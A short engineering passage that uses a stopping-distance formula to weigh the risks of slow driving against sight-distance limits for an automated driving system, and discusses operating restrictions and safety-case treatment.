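Driving slowly can create new risks, because other drivers may not expect it. The stopping formula gives a rough estimate of these risks. A driver doing 100 km/h who comes up behind a car doing 62 km/h closes at 10.6 m/s. With a reaction time of 1.5 s and braking at 5 m/s², that driver needs a gap of 27 m to slow to the other car's speed, compared with 119 m to stop behind a stationary car. For an attentive driver, a slow car is therefore a much smaller problem than one that has stopped in the lane. The formula does not cover inattentive drivers, or those who overtake on a country road and meet oncoming traffic.

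How much this matters depends on the difference in speed. Lorries are limited to 80 km/h on German motorways, so a car driving at that speed in the right-hand lane is not unusual, but one driving at 50 km/h in free-flowing traffic is. If the formula gives a speed far below that of the surrounding traffic, the better restriction is to exclude the road or allow the system only in traffic jams.

The safety case should treat slow driving as a hazard and include an estimate of the crashes it causes. That hazard doesn't justify driving too fast to stop within the distance the car can see. On an unlit wet road, drivers behind may prefer 80 km/h to 62 km/h, but at 80 km/h the car could no longer stop in time for a person in its lane.
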